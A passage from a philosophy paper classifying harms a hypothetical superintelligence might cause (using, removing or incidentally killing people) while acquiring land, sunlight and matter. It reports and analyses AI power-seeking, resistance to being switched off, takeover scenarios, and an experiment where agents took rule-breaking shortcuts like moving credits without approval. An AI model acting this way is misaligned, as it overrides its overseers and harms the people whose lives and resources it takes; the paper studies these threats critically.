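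The machine's alternative is important for a different reason. A lesser-evil justification applies only when the harm is needed to prevent something worse. If matter was available nearby, the machine didn't need to kill a thousand people to save the million, so it can't justify the killing in this way, however low we set the standard for using people. In the version with living tissue, it could at least argue that the killing was necessary.

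A machine that takes people's bodies only for their chemical elements still uses those people, even though a pond and a heap of coal would have supplied the same elements. Likewise, someone who pushes a man in front of a trolley to stop it uses him, even though any sufficiently heavy object would have worked.

### Occupied land

The two versions differ most clearly over land. In the site case, the machine needs the ground clear of people. If the means principle covers only bodies, this is removal, and the inhabitants are in the same position as the hiker. If it also covers property, the machine uses the inhabitants when it clears the ground, because the works depend on land that belongs to them. Even if they were tenants or had no legal title, Quong could say that the machine needs the space they occupy. Walen's view also seems to favour the inhabitants, because the machine, like the agent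 in Rescue Ahead, has to use the place where they are.

Suppose instead that the machine lets everyone walk away before it starts. If it has taken the fields that fed them and they starve, they die because they lost the land, much as Bryson would die from losing his drugs. If it has taken only a disused quarry and they later drown in the flood, the loss of the quarry has little to do with their deaths. Quong's test treats the quarry and the fields alike if the inhabitants rightfully own both. Walen's approach distinguishes them, and it seems more plausible that the strength of the inhabitants' complaint should depend on what they needed the land for.

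Historians of colonialism have drawn a similar contrast between taking land and exploiting labour. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, Wolfe (2006) describes settlers as trying to dissolve native societies while building a new society on the land they seize. In his account, other colonisers wanted native people's labour, but settlers mainly wanted their land, so native people were chiefly in the way. Wolfe calls this a logic of elimination, which he distinguishes from genocide, though it has sometimes taken that form.

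His use of "elimination" is broader than the philosophers' because it includes dissolving a society without killing its members. But settlers who drove people off their land fit the site case well. On a principle restricted to bodies, the settlers only removed those people, while on Quong's they also used them, because the new society depended on land that rightfully belonged to the people driven off. It would be strange if how badly the settlers behaved depended greatly on whether they count as having used people, so the history counts to some extent against the idea that removing people is a markedly lesser wrong.

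Colonisers often wanted both land and labour. In *Settler Colonialism as a Structure*, Zwiers (2025) compares plantations in the Dutch East Indies with those in the Mississippi Delta, where planters settled the land and had enslaved people cultivate it. In the early nineteenth century, the colonial officer Johannes van den Bosch bought a plantation in western Java. He described the land around it as an empty wilderness that he had brought under control, but local people lived there, and he set about "teaching" them to do agricultural work.

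A principle that starts from property rights protects people's land only as far as the land is rightfully theirs. This is a weakness, because anyone who wants to take occupied land will find it convenient to describe it as empty, and an agent who has persuaded himself that the inhabitants have no real claim to it will also conclude that he isn't using them. Quong would say that the agent is mistaken, since what matters is who actually has the claim. But a superintelligence would have to act on its own judgement about who has the claim, which is much easier to get wrong than whose body is whose.

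Its judgement might also be right. On Quong's view, legal title doesn't settle what people rightfully hold. A thousand people in a large and fertile valley might hold more than their fair share of the world. If so, some of the land might rightfully belong to the million who need the works, and the machine could build on that part without using anything that belonged to the inhabitants. That wouldn't entitle it to kill them to clear the site, because they would still have their rights against being killed.

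Similar questions arise in a debate about war. Cécile Fabre's book *Cosmopolitan War* defends "subsistence wars", in which very poor people fight for resources that richer people owe them. Statman objects in *Fabre's Crusade for Justice* that the book would permit far more wars than traditional just war theory does. Tadros's *Resource Wars* (2014) is part of the same debate, and Fabre replied to Statman, Tadros and two other critics in *Rights, Justice and War* (2014).

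Suppose soldiers in such a war kill the people guarding a well. Quong's test implies that the soldiers use the guards if the water rightfully belongs to the guards, but only remove them if it belongs to the soldiers' side, even though the soldiers' plan and the guards' deaths may be the same in both cases. On a principle that covers only bodies, the soldiers remove the guards either way. Ownership still matters, because guards who withhold water they owe to people dying of thirst may be liable to some harm, while guards protecting their own supply probably aren't.

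### Sunlight and air

Many things people need to live, such as sunlight, belong to nobody in particular. Suppose the works stand on empty ground, but their solar collectors shade the whole valley, so the crops fail and the thousand people starve. The machine doesn't need anything to happen to the inhabitants, because it would have collected the same sunlight if the valley had been empty. So if the means principle covers only bodies, these deaths are a side effect, like the deaths in the flood.

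The property version gives the same answer if sunlight is like the driftwood, which Albert could take because neither swimmer had a prior claim to it. But nobody was depending on the wood to stay alive before Albert reached it, whereas the people in the valley were already living on the sunlight when the machine arrived. They are more like a swimmer who has been clinging to the driftwood for an hour when someone stronger pulls it away. Many people would think this swimmer has acquired some claim to the wood, although she never bought it.

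The inhabitants might have a claim to the sunlight even if they didn't get there first. In *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation*, Brown discusses the principle that everyone has a claim to an equally valuable share of the planet's natural resources. If this principle is true and sunlight counts as one of those resources, a machine that took all the sunlight in the valley could be taking the inhabitants' share. On Quong's view, it would then be using them.

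Brown thinks the principle has intuitive appeal but is of little use until its supporters can explain how to compare the values of different bundles of resources. In the valley, if the machine replaced the lost sunlight with grain of equal value, it might have taken nothing that the inhabitants were entitled to keep. But an hour of sunlight may be worth much more to the works than to a wheat field, and it isn't clear which value should determine how much grain the machine owes. Armstrong argues in *Natural Resources* that egalitarians should adopt a more complex position on such resources, so even egalitarians may disagree about each person's share.

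Air is simpler in one respect, because people die within minutes without it. Suppose the works draw so much oxygen from the valley that everyone suffocates. We don't need a theory of equal shares to think that people have a prior claim to the air they are about to breathe. Parry points out in *The Scope of the Means Principle* that a system that lets people acquire unowned things must be justifiable to anyone it leaves unable to meet important needs. A right to take the last breathable air could hardly be justified to the people who would suffocate. Since losing the air would kill them, Walen's reasoning would make their claim to it as strong as Bryson's claim to his drugs.

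But a claim to enough air to live on doesn't extend to the whole atmosphere. The machine could take a good deal of oxygen and sunlight without leaving anyone in the valley short, and under either version of the principle it would not be using the people there.

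## Where does resource acquisition by a superintelligence fall?

The superintelligence in the valley needs one site for one set of works, but many researchers who worry about advanced AI think that an AI with almost any goal would want land, energy and matter, and would want nobody to interfere with it. If they are right, a machine with no particular interest in people could still take the resources people live on. It isn't obvious whether that would be using people, removing them or neither.

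### Why almost any goal calls for resources

The argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), who described several "drives", or tendencies that an AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on that paper, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them. Omohundro thinks that space, time, free energy and matter help with almost every goal, and that nothing in the goal of playing chess makes the robot care whom it hurts to get them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he adds that a system has a reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from using them.

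The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis, in 2012. He held that certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even a modest goal may not limit an agent's use of resources much. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and keep checking as long as it had no better use for those resources.

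Bostrom also remarked that human beings might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources. The agent therefore has a reason to use them, and a reason to eliminate them if they are threats.

### How far would a capable agent go?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that resources and power would help with many goals, but denies that this is enough to predict a catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. We would also have to show that many agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future, and Thorstad thinks the leading arguments don't show this.

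Others have raised related doubts. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), staying in existence can serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more broadly that the usual scenarios assume a single overriding goal, whereas an agent with many values has to compromise between them.

The best-known formal argument for convergence comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues, who in 2021 proved theorems about agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. They defined the power that an agent has in a state *s* as

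Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight each step gets relative to the one before. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have. So a state gives an agent more power if the agent is better placed there to get whatever it turns out to want.

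Turner and colleagues showed that states with more options tend to have more power, meaning that most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour them. A machine that is switched off has only one option, so most shufflings favour staying on.

Thorstad replies that this proves nothing about taking resources from other people, about which Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture. He also doubts that we can predict an agent's behavior by counting shufflings. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swap the numbers, we get the values of a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more criminal shufflings without making him any more likely to commit a crime. This seems right about an agent that has learned its values well, but the theorems don't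 address whether training will teach a superintelligence its values that well.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the convergence thesis. He understands power as having a wider range of options, where each option is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent that maximises expected value can't do worse by having extra options, since it can ignore them. But we can't always tell which of two positions gives more power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between the ability to rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, and the ability to make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that likes every outcome except one will choose the first ability, while an agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second, because it gives that outcome a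 chance of 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 9.

Tarsney concludes that we often can't predict what an agent will seek without knowing something about its goals, except when it has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. That power would tempt agents with most goals, unless gaining it required great sacrifices or they could expect to do very well without it. A superintelligence is more likely than any other agent to have that chance, so the problem of ranking options is least serious for a superintelligence.

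However, one person can have power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would accept any topping another suggested. Each of them has complete power over the pizza. An AI's search for resources harms people only if it takes something they would otherwise have had, or damages something they need.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even randomly selected desires would favour certain choices, such as those that leave less to chance. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but doubts that disempowering humanity would keep them open, since it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. An AI that spared people for this reason would be keeping them because they might prove useful, and that motive makes it less likely to remove people but not necessarily less likely to use them.

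Experiments on current AI agents provide some small-scale evidence. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven realistic computing tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one task, the agent could deal with a budget shortfall by moving credits from another team without approval. The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers two studies of self-preservation and finds weak positive evidence in both, but neither study tested whether models acquire resources.

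So there is good reason to expect a superintelligence to find resources useful, but weaker reason to expect it to take them regardless of how much this harms people. The rest of this section is about an AI that does take them.

### Rivals, occupants and casualties

The most famous statement of the danger is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither loves you nor hates you, but "you are made of atoms it can use for something else" (as worded in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*). Read literally, this describes use, but Yudkowsky has other reasons for expecting people to die, most of which don't involve making anything out of their bodies. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares also consider that people might build a rival AI, that they live where the superintelligence would build, and that its industry could make the Earth too hot for them.

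An AI that kills people to stop them from building a rival is removing a threat, as long as we ask how it would fare if people disappeared now. We can't ask how it would fare if people had never existed, because then nobody would have built it.

Very few people could build a rival superintelligence. Suppose the AI releases a disease to kill the world's computer scientists and can't stop it from spreading to everyone else. If a rice farmer dies of it, her death is a side effect, because the plan would have worked just as well had she been immune. But if the AI kills her because her grandchildren might become computer scientists, its plan does depend on what happens to her, so her death is eliminative even though she isn't a threat herself.

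People might also become threats because of what the AI does to them. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that a superintelligence with almost any goal would want the resources we depend on, and that it would see us as a threat to its goals because it would correctly recognise that we don't want to give them up. Killing people who resist is elimination, as with the guards in the valley. But these people are dangerous to the AI only because it is taking what they need, much as a householder is dangerous to a burglar. This makes killing them very different from vaporising the falling man, who endangers a woman who has done nothing to him.

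One commenter on the online essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* thinks a superintelligence's infrastructure would probably get in the way of humanity's existence at some point. This is different from humanity getting in the way of the infrastructure. If the AI needs the ground under a city, it has to remove the people who live there. If it builds on the farmland that feeds the city, those people starve as a side effect. The same factory could kill some people in the first way and others in the second.

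Heat could kill far more people than construction. Humanity uses roughly 2 × 10^13 watts, and the Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. If an AI ran its industry on nuclear fusion and doubled the world's energy use about twelve and a half times, its waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight. The Earth would then have to radiate twice as much heat into space. Because radiation increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature, that temperature would have to rise by about 19%, or roughly 50°C.

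That would kill almost everyone, but the deaths would be a side effect, like the drownings in the flood case, because the plan doesn't require them. They would probably still count as a side effect under Quong's test, because the AI only needs to get rid of its heat, and a planet with no air or water could radiate that heat too. If the AI instead used the oceans as coolant and boiled them away, it would need the water, and how to classify the deaths would depend on whether people have a claim to it.

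### What are eight billion bodies worth?

The remaining reason is the one in Yudkowsky's remark, that people's bodies are useful material. If the world's roughly 8 billion people have an average mass of 50 kg, their combined mass is about 4 × 10^11 kg. The Earth's mass is about 6 × 10^24 kg, roughly 15 trillion times as much.

(8 × 10^9 × 50 kg) ÷ (6 × 10^24 kg) ≈ 7 × 10^−14

Human bodies make up about one part in 15 trillion of the Earth's mass. An AI might be more interested in carbon than in the rock and iron that make up most of the planet, but the air alone contains more than 10,000 times as much carbon as all human bodies combined. Our bodies would also make poor fuel. If burning one released 500 million joules, burning everyone would release 4 × 10^18 joules, which the Earth receives from the Sun in less than half a minute.

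An agent that wants matter or energy would gain far more from land, sunlight and the rest of the planet than from human bodies, which would provide almost none of either. Most of the harm to people would come from losing these resources or from living next to the industry that used them.

The AI might still take bodies apart. If it were already taking apart everything around them, leaving them out might take extra work, and even a tiny gain can be worth the effort of collecting it. Muehlhauser and Bostrom quote the atoms remark while discussing the resources that people depend on, and it works better as a warning about those resources than as a prediction that an AI would seek people out for their carbon.

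The calculation also shows that "opportunistic" is a poor label for the literal version of the remark. The word suggests that the AI benefits from its victims' presence, but people don't add any matter to the Earth. Their atoms came from soil, water and air, so an AI that meant to convert the whole planet would have had the same atoms if those people had never been born, probably in a more convenient form.

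The AI still uses its victims, as does the machine that takes carbon and water from the bodies of people in the valley, so Tadros's word "manipulative" fits better. The size of the gain doesn't matter, since someone who kills a stranger to sell his hair uses him even if the hair is worth very little.

But if that is what counts as using people, a rule against it would protect very little. A ban on using human bodies would put about one part in 15 trillion of the Earth's matter off limits. A superintelligence that strictly obeyed the ban but observed no other limits could still take the farmland, the sunlight and the oceans, and everyone could still die. People would also need protection either against removal and side effects or against losing the things they live on.

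Such protection would also take only a small share of a superintelligence's resources, so according to *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, AIs might keep humanity alive if they cared about us even slightly. The paper also argues that technologically mature AIs would have no practical use for humanity, and so no reason to treat people as we treat factory-farmed animals, whose suffering is a by-product of getting something valuable out of them.

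Yudkowsky's reply, given in a comment on the essay, imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with collectors. Letting enough light through to the Earth would take about the same share of the AI's resources as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's wealth, and billionaires don't give you a couple of dollars. The proportion is about right, since the Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Another reader answers that people do make some effort to preserve endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough for us. Both arguments depend on how much the AI cares. The AI has no reason to want people gone in either argument, so if it blocked the light, the deaths would be a side effect that it could have avoided by using a tiny share of its resources.

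The essay is about mature AIs. An earlier system might still need people to run power stations and make computer chips. If it forced them to do this work, it would be using them in the same way as the builders in the valley. The main danger might therefore shift from use towards removal and side effects as the AI came to depend less on people.

### An AI that does what is morally right

The argument for convergence applies even if the AI's goal is good. As Yudkowsky points out in the passage quoted on the LessWrong Wiki, filling a galaxy with happy beings requires matter and energy, just as making paperclips does.

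In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses a proposal to build an AI with the goal of doing whatever is morally right. This appeals because the AI could work out what is right better than we can. But Bostrom warns that we might not like the result. If the right thing to do is to create as much pleasure, and as little suffering, as possible, the AI might convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter organised to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. Human brains are unlikely to be the most efficient arrangement, so we would probably all die.

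Bostrom doesn't claim that this theory of morality is correct. The AI's belief that it is doing the right thing also doesn't affect how we should classify the harm. Different parts of the project would harm people in different ways.

| What the AI does | If the means principle covers only bodies | If it also covers rightful property |
|---|---|---|
| Turns people's bodies into hedonium | Use | Use |
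| Clears a city to get at the ground beneath it | Removal | Use, if the inhabitants have a claim to the ground |
| Collects sunlight before it reaches the Earth | Side effect | Use, if people have a prior claim to some of it |
| Kills people who try to stop it | Removal | Use, if they are defending what is rightfully theirs |
| Converts distant galaxies | None of these, if nobody is there | Possibly a taking of people's share |

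Converting people's bodies differs from most removals. In the site case, the superintelligence would be satisfied if the inhabitants moved elsewhere. The AI in Bostrom's example wouldn't be, because wherever people went, their bodies would contain matter it could use to produce more pleasure. Converting a body removes the person and uses the body in a single act. This counts as use even on the narrowest version of the means principle, and the only claim about property it requires is that people's bodies are their own.

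Other moral projects might need people alive. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which someone asks a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The superintelligence gives every living person several tumours so that it can test millions of untried compounds on them. It benefits from its victims' presence and could not do without it, since rock and sunlight cannot replace human patients. It resembles Quinn's doctors who leave patients untreated to learn about a disease, except that it also causes the disease.

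Thorstad presented GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's older models, with the idea of infecting everyone with tumours. It rejected the idea and said it would aim to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This shows that a language model can recognise the objection, but not that a much more capable system would give it enough weight when acting on its own.

Bostrom's AI could avoid most of the harm while completing nearly all of its project. He suggests that it could leave humanity the Milky Way and convert everything else, which on his figures would still give it a hundred billion galaxies. It would then not need to kill anyone, take anyone's body or clear anyone's home. If it took the Earth as well, it would kill everyone for a tiny increase in the total amount of pleasure.

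Whether the AI would wrong anyone by taking the other galaxies depends on whether people have a claim to them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats losing almost all of these resources as a serious loss for humanity's future, even if everyone alive is safe and comfortable. By its estimate, about 4 billion galaxies are within reach, so if everyone now alive had an equal claim, each person would be entitled to about half a galaxy. Even then, an AI that built something around one of your stars hardly seems to be using you, especially if you would never have known the star existed. People have a much stronger claim to the Earth and its sunlight, because they already depend on both and would die without them.

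The AI might reply that the Earth's resources should go to the beings who would enjoy them most. A similar argument had some force in the valley, because the million people who needed the works already existed and some of the land might rightfully have been theirs. But the minds that hedonium would support don't exist, and never will unless the AI takes the resources and makes them. Someone who will exist only if I take your house probably can't already have a claim to it. If these minds have no claim to the Earth, the AI can't say that it is returning the Earth to its rightful owners. It would have to argue that creating them matters enough to override the claims of the people who are already here.

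## How should a plan be judged that both removes people and uses what they had?

Turning people's bodies into hedonium is a single act, but most plans that both remove people and use what they had are carried out in stages. For example, soldiers kill the defenders of a hill and then put their own guns on it, and settlers drive people off their land and then farm it.

The valley case can be adapted to include both. Suppose the works stand on a hillside above the village, and the thousand people keep climbing up to switch them off. The superintelligence kills them so that the works can run. A month later, it builds a second plant on their empty fields. The killing looks like removal, but the superintelligence has also benefited from the villagers' land.

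### Can a killing be partly opportunistic?

Seth Lazar thinks that killings can be more or less opportunistic. He needs this idea to defend the main claim of *Sparing Civilians*, that killing civilians in war is almost always worse than killing soldiers. But he counts killing civilians to cut the enemy's production as eliminative. He also suggests that it might be permissible to kill one person eliminatively to save, say, four lives besides one's own, whereas an opportunistic killing would have to save many more. Together, these views seem to make killing munitions workers rather easy to justify. Lazar answers that most killing in war is partly eliminative and partly opportunistic, and that it is more opportunistic when the victims are civilians.

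McMahan, in *Comment on "Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War"*, gives an example of harm that is both eliminative and opportunistic. An army may kill enemy soldiers to end the threat they pose and also to intimidate their comrades.

Walen objects that only motives can be mixed in this way. He distinguishes an act from an action, which is an act performed for particular reasons. The same bombing run is one action if the crew aims at a barracks and another if it aims at the people next door. Walen holds that an act is permissible if at least one justification for it succeeds, no matter how many bad justifications people could also offer.

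The remaining question is whether bad motives can make a permissible act wrong. Walen imagines three people who each turn a trolley away from five people and towards one. All three know that they are permitted either to turn it or to leave it alone. The first turns it only to save the five. The second hates the man on the side track and is glad to kill him, but would have saved the five anyway. The third wouldn't have acted to save the five, and turns the trolley only because she wants the man dead and knows that his death can be justified.

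Walen thinks the person with mixed motives does nothing impermissible. The purely malicious person may violate a right not to be killed out of malice, but this is a much smaller wrong than murder. Similarly, if a soldier has a good enough eliminative reason to kill some civilians, and that reason guides him, the killing doesn't become impermissible just because he also hopes to frighten the others.

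That seems right when the eliminative reason is good enough. But whatever the agent's motives, a plan's benefits can also come partly from removing people and partly from using them, and this matters when the eliminative reason isn't good enough. Under the invented standards from earlier, removing one person must save at least ten others, and using one person must save at least fifty. Killing a thousand people would then have to save at least 10,000 as removal or 50,000 as use. Suppose that clearing the villagers off the hillside saves 8,000 people, and that tissue from their bodies saves another 5,000.

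The standard for use is five times as high, so a life saved by using the villagers should count for only a fifth as much as one saved by removing them. The 5,000 lives saved by the tissue are then equivalent to 1,000 saved by removal. This lowers the total from 13,000, which looks like enough to justify removing the villagers, to 9,000, so the killing isn't justified. If the tissue saved 10,000 people, the weighted total would be exactly 10,000.

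Walen doubts that an opportunistic reason would ever be decisive in this way. If it were, he says, it would help show that the killing was justified. That seems correct, and it suggests a version of Lazar's idea that doesn't depend on motives. On this version, a killing is more opportunistic if more of the good it does comes from using the victims.

Attacks on civilians are probably more opportunistic by this measure. Walen himself points out that most civilians contribute so little to a war that killing a few would barely reduce the threat, and that killing enough to make a difference would usually be disproportionate. But killing a few might terrorise the rest.

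### Why were the villagers in the way?

In *Nonresponsible Killers*, McMahan notes that a person can be a threat in relation to one danger and a bystander in relation to another. Suppose someone kills her to stop the threat she poses, foreseeing that her death will also avert a threat from someone else. McMahan calls this killing eliminative but with an exploitative effect. He sets the complication aside, but we can't avoid it in the adapted valley case, because we have to decide how the fields are related to the killing.

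The machine may have killed the villagers only because they kept switching off the works, and would have done so even if their fields had been useless to it. Similarly, someone who kills an attacker in self-defence and then takes his boots may be a thief, but he didn't kill for the boots. In that case, the machine would have to justify the killing as removal, and answer separately to anyone who had inherited the fields.

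Alternatively, the machine may have killed the villagers both to end the interruptions and to get a site for a second plant. The month's delay makes no difference. If the means principle covers only bodies, this is still removal, because an empty hillside and empty fields would have served the machine just as well. If the principle also covers property, part of the benefit comes from using the villagers, and that part should count for less, as the benefit from the tissue did.

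The villagers may also have been in the way only because the machine wanted their land. Suppose the works need the fields, and the villagers started climbing the hill when the machine began taking the fields. If it had built elsewhere, they would have left it alone. The machine did kill them for obstructing it, but they were obstructing its attempt to use their land.

One of Lazar's examples of eliminative killing has the same structure. As Tramel describes it, enemy soldiers are holding a hill that we need, and we would gladly occupy it without killing anyone. The machine could likewise claim that it would gladly take the fields without killing anyone, but being willing to take something peacefully doesn't give anyone a right to it.

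In this version, calling the killing "removal" shouldn't make it easier to justify. Otherwise, an agent without a good enough reason to use people's land could start taking it, wait for them to resist, and then have to meet only the lower standard for removing them. The machine has to justify taking the fields before it can treat the villagers' resistance as an obstacle to remove.

### Does the agent's purpose change the kind of harm?

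To tell these versions apart, we have to ask what the machine would have done if the fields had been useless or if it had found land elsewhere. That comes close to asking what it intended. Quinn and Tadros think an agent's intentions affect what kind of harm it does, while Quong thinks they are irrelevant.

Lazar's view is in between. McMahan objected that philosophers had always understood eliminative killing as a kind of intended killing, and that Lazar confused matters by applying the term to side effects. In *A Reply to McMahan*, Lazar says his definition improves on Quinn's. He thinks intention is one of several things that can make a killing worse, along with recklessness and the victim's vulnerability.

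Tadros admits that his view has some awkward results. If someone who hates the man on the side track asks whether she may turn the trolley, it seems odd to answer that it depends on her motives. It would also be odd for a well-meaning but clumsy person to stop her so that he could try to pull the switch with better motives. Walen adds that if intending harm is what makes an act wrong, turning the trolley out of hatred should be at least as bad as toppling a large man into its path, since the person who topples him is at least trying to save five people. Yet hardly anyone would call the hateful person at the switch a murderer.

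In reply, Tadros offers cases where intentions do seem to decide what is permissible. In one, members of a gang rob a post office after they have all promised to kill the relatives of anyone who backs out. One member takes part only because of the threat, while the others would have done it anyway. Only she can plead duress, although they all face the same threat.

In another case, two people separately put poison in the pipe that supplies a man's house. Either dose alone would kill him slowly and painfully, but together they kill him quickly. One of the two may be acting permissibly if she can't save him and adds her poison only to spare him pain, but she would not be if she added the same dose because she wanted him dead.

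Walen explains both cases by what the people in them were prepared to do. If the threat were lifted, the reluctant robber would stop and the others would carry on. Walen calls an intention illicit if it could direct the agent to do something impermissible in other circumstances. A person can therefore act for a bad reason without an illicit intention. For example, someone might gladly kill an enemy with a trolley to save five people but never kill him otherwise. Walen accepts the counterintuitive result that the malicious poisoner is guilty of something like attempted murder or attempted manslaughter, even though her victim is dead.

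Walen's approach is useful for thinking about a superintelligence, whether or not he is right about guilt. Even if the superintelligence's purpose in killing the villagers made no difference to whether it could permissibly kill them, knowing that purpose would help us predict whom it might kill next.

Nye, in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, goes further than Walen. Suppose you can save either your rival or five other swimmers from drowning, and you are going to save the five. Mind-readers promise to rescue a child as well, but only if you act partly with the intention that your rival die. If it were seriously wrong to intend his death, you would have to refuse the offer and let the child die. Nye thinks refusing would show a monstrous concern for the purity of your intentions.

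But Nye doesn't abandon double effect. On his version, a benefit counts for much less in favour of an act if it comes at someone else's expense, whatever the agent intends. In his example, someone who has been eating Soylent Green learns that the manufacturer makes it by killing children. She didn't intend any harm to them before she found out, but the case against buying it was always stronger than she thought. His principle is similar to the discount applied to the villagers' tissue, though he leaves its size vague.

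The most persuasive case on the other side is Parry's Costly Icy Trolley, in *The Scope of the Means Principle*. Billy is again sliding towards the trolley, but this time stopping him would cost Sarah an arm. She is willing to lose it and reaches out for him, but then she sees five people further down the track and holds back so that Billy's body will slow the trolley and save them. Parry thinks this is wrong. In a variation, Sarah knows about the five but holds back only because she wants to keep her arm, and Parry thinks this is permissible.

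Sarah does the same thing in both versions, with the same results, so it is hard to see what could make the difference except her purpose. Quong's test can't distinguish the two. Nye seems committed to saying that Sarah may hold back in both, because he says a rescuer may do so in a version of McMahan's case of the accident victim whose organs could save others. In his view, the risk to the rescuer permits the omission. Walen could say that Sarah's intention is illicit if it would also have led her to let Billy slide when she could have saved him without any sacrifice. It quite likely would have, since she was ready to lose an arm for him until she noticed that he could be useful.

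Parry's case suggests that an agent's purpose sometimes matters, but only when the agent was permitted not to help. The villagers have a right not to be killed, whatever the superintelligence's purpose. The case would be more relevant if the superintelligence had let a landslide bury the village because it wanted the ground, and rescuing the villagers would have required a great sacrifice.

### What could count as an AI's intention?

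On either view, it would be useful to know which effects an AI's plan depends on. Computer scientists have been trying to define this precisely. According to *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), Berreby and colleagues wrote rules in 2017 that forbid an action if it is bad in itself, if it produces a good effect through a bad one, or if its overall effects are bad.

That same year, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* proposed a formal definition of a means. Roughly, an effect is a side effect if the agent could still achieve its goal with the things involved in that effect removed, and a means otherwise. This test is close to Quong's, and it detects removal poorly because it would count the hiker's fall from the bridge as a side effect.

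In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) look at the agent's reasons instead. In their initial definition, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. But he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

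When an agent has several reasons for acting, guaranteeing one outcome may not be enough to change its mind, so Ward and colleagues look for a set of outcomes that would be enough together. They require that no smaller part of the set would be enough, which excludes effects that played no part in the decision.

The last step deals with chance. A spy sends signals to lure submarines into a minefield. If a signal gets lost and a submarine happens to sail into the minefield anyway, the spy hasn't intentionally caused this. So Ward and colleagues guarantee outcomes only in particular circumstances, again choosing no more of them than they need. The resulting condition is

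E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π′, with *Y* held fixed in *W*]

Here π is the policy the agent follows, π′ is an alternative policy, and *U* is the agent's total utility. *Y* is a set of outcomes, held at the values they would have had under π, and *W* is the set of circumstances in which they are held fixed. If the condition is true, and would be false for any smaller *Y* or *W*, the agent intends those outcomes in those circumstances.

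The expected values come from the agent's own model of the world. So if Louis is driving to his uncle's house to murder him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle, Louis doesn't kill him intentionally.

We usually can't inspect an AI's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. We guarantee the outcome in the AI's actual environment and see whether the AI behaves differently. In one of their examples, an AI was trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the AI, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin hadn't been a sufficient reason for running there. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and subjective versions agree if the AI acts optimally after every such change and departs from its original policy only when it gains by doing so.

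### Changing one feature of the valley plan

We can use this definition to check whether the villagers' fields were a bonus. Suppose that running the works without interruption is worth 6 units to the machine, the fields are worth 2, and killing the villagers causes a delay that loses it 3. Killing them is then worth 6 + 2 − 3 = 5. If we guaranteed that nobody would interfere with the works, sparing the villagers would be worth 6, and the machine would spare them. If we gave it the fields instead, sparing the villagers would be worth only 2, and it would still kill them. So it intends to stop the interference, and the fields are a bonus.

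If the fields were worth 5, killing the villagers would be worth 8. Sparing them would be worth 6 if the works were safe, or 5 if the machine already had the fields, so neither guarantee alone would save them. With both guarantees, sparing them would be worth 11, so the machine would let them live. Both benefits were therefore part of the plan. We would miss this if we tested only one guarantee at a time, because the machine would still kill for the other benefit.

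The test doesn't separate removal from use, because an agent intends something in both cases. To tell them apart, we also have to imagine the valley empty.

| Case in the valley | What we guarantee | Does the machine drop the harmful step? | Would the works run in an empty valley? | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flood | The people downstream drown anyway | No | Yes | Side effect |
| The site | The ground is clear anyway | Yes | Yes | Removal |
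| The forced labour | Someone else does the work | Yes | No | Use |

As with the carbon and water, we have to keep the rest of the plan fixed when we imagine the valley empty.

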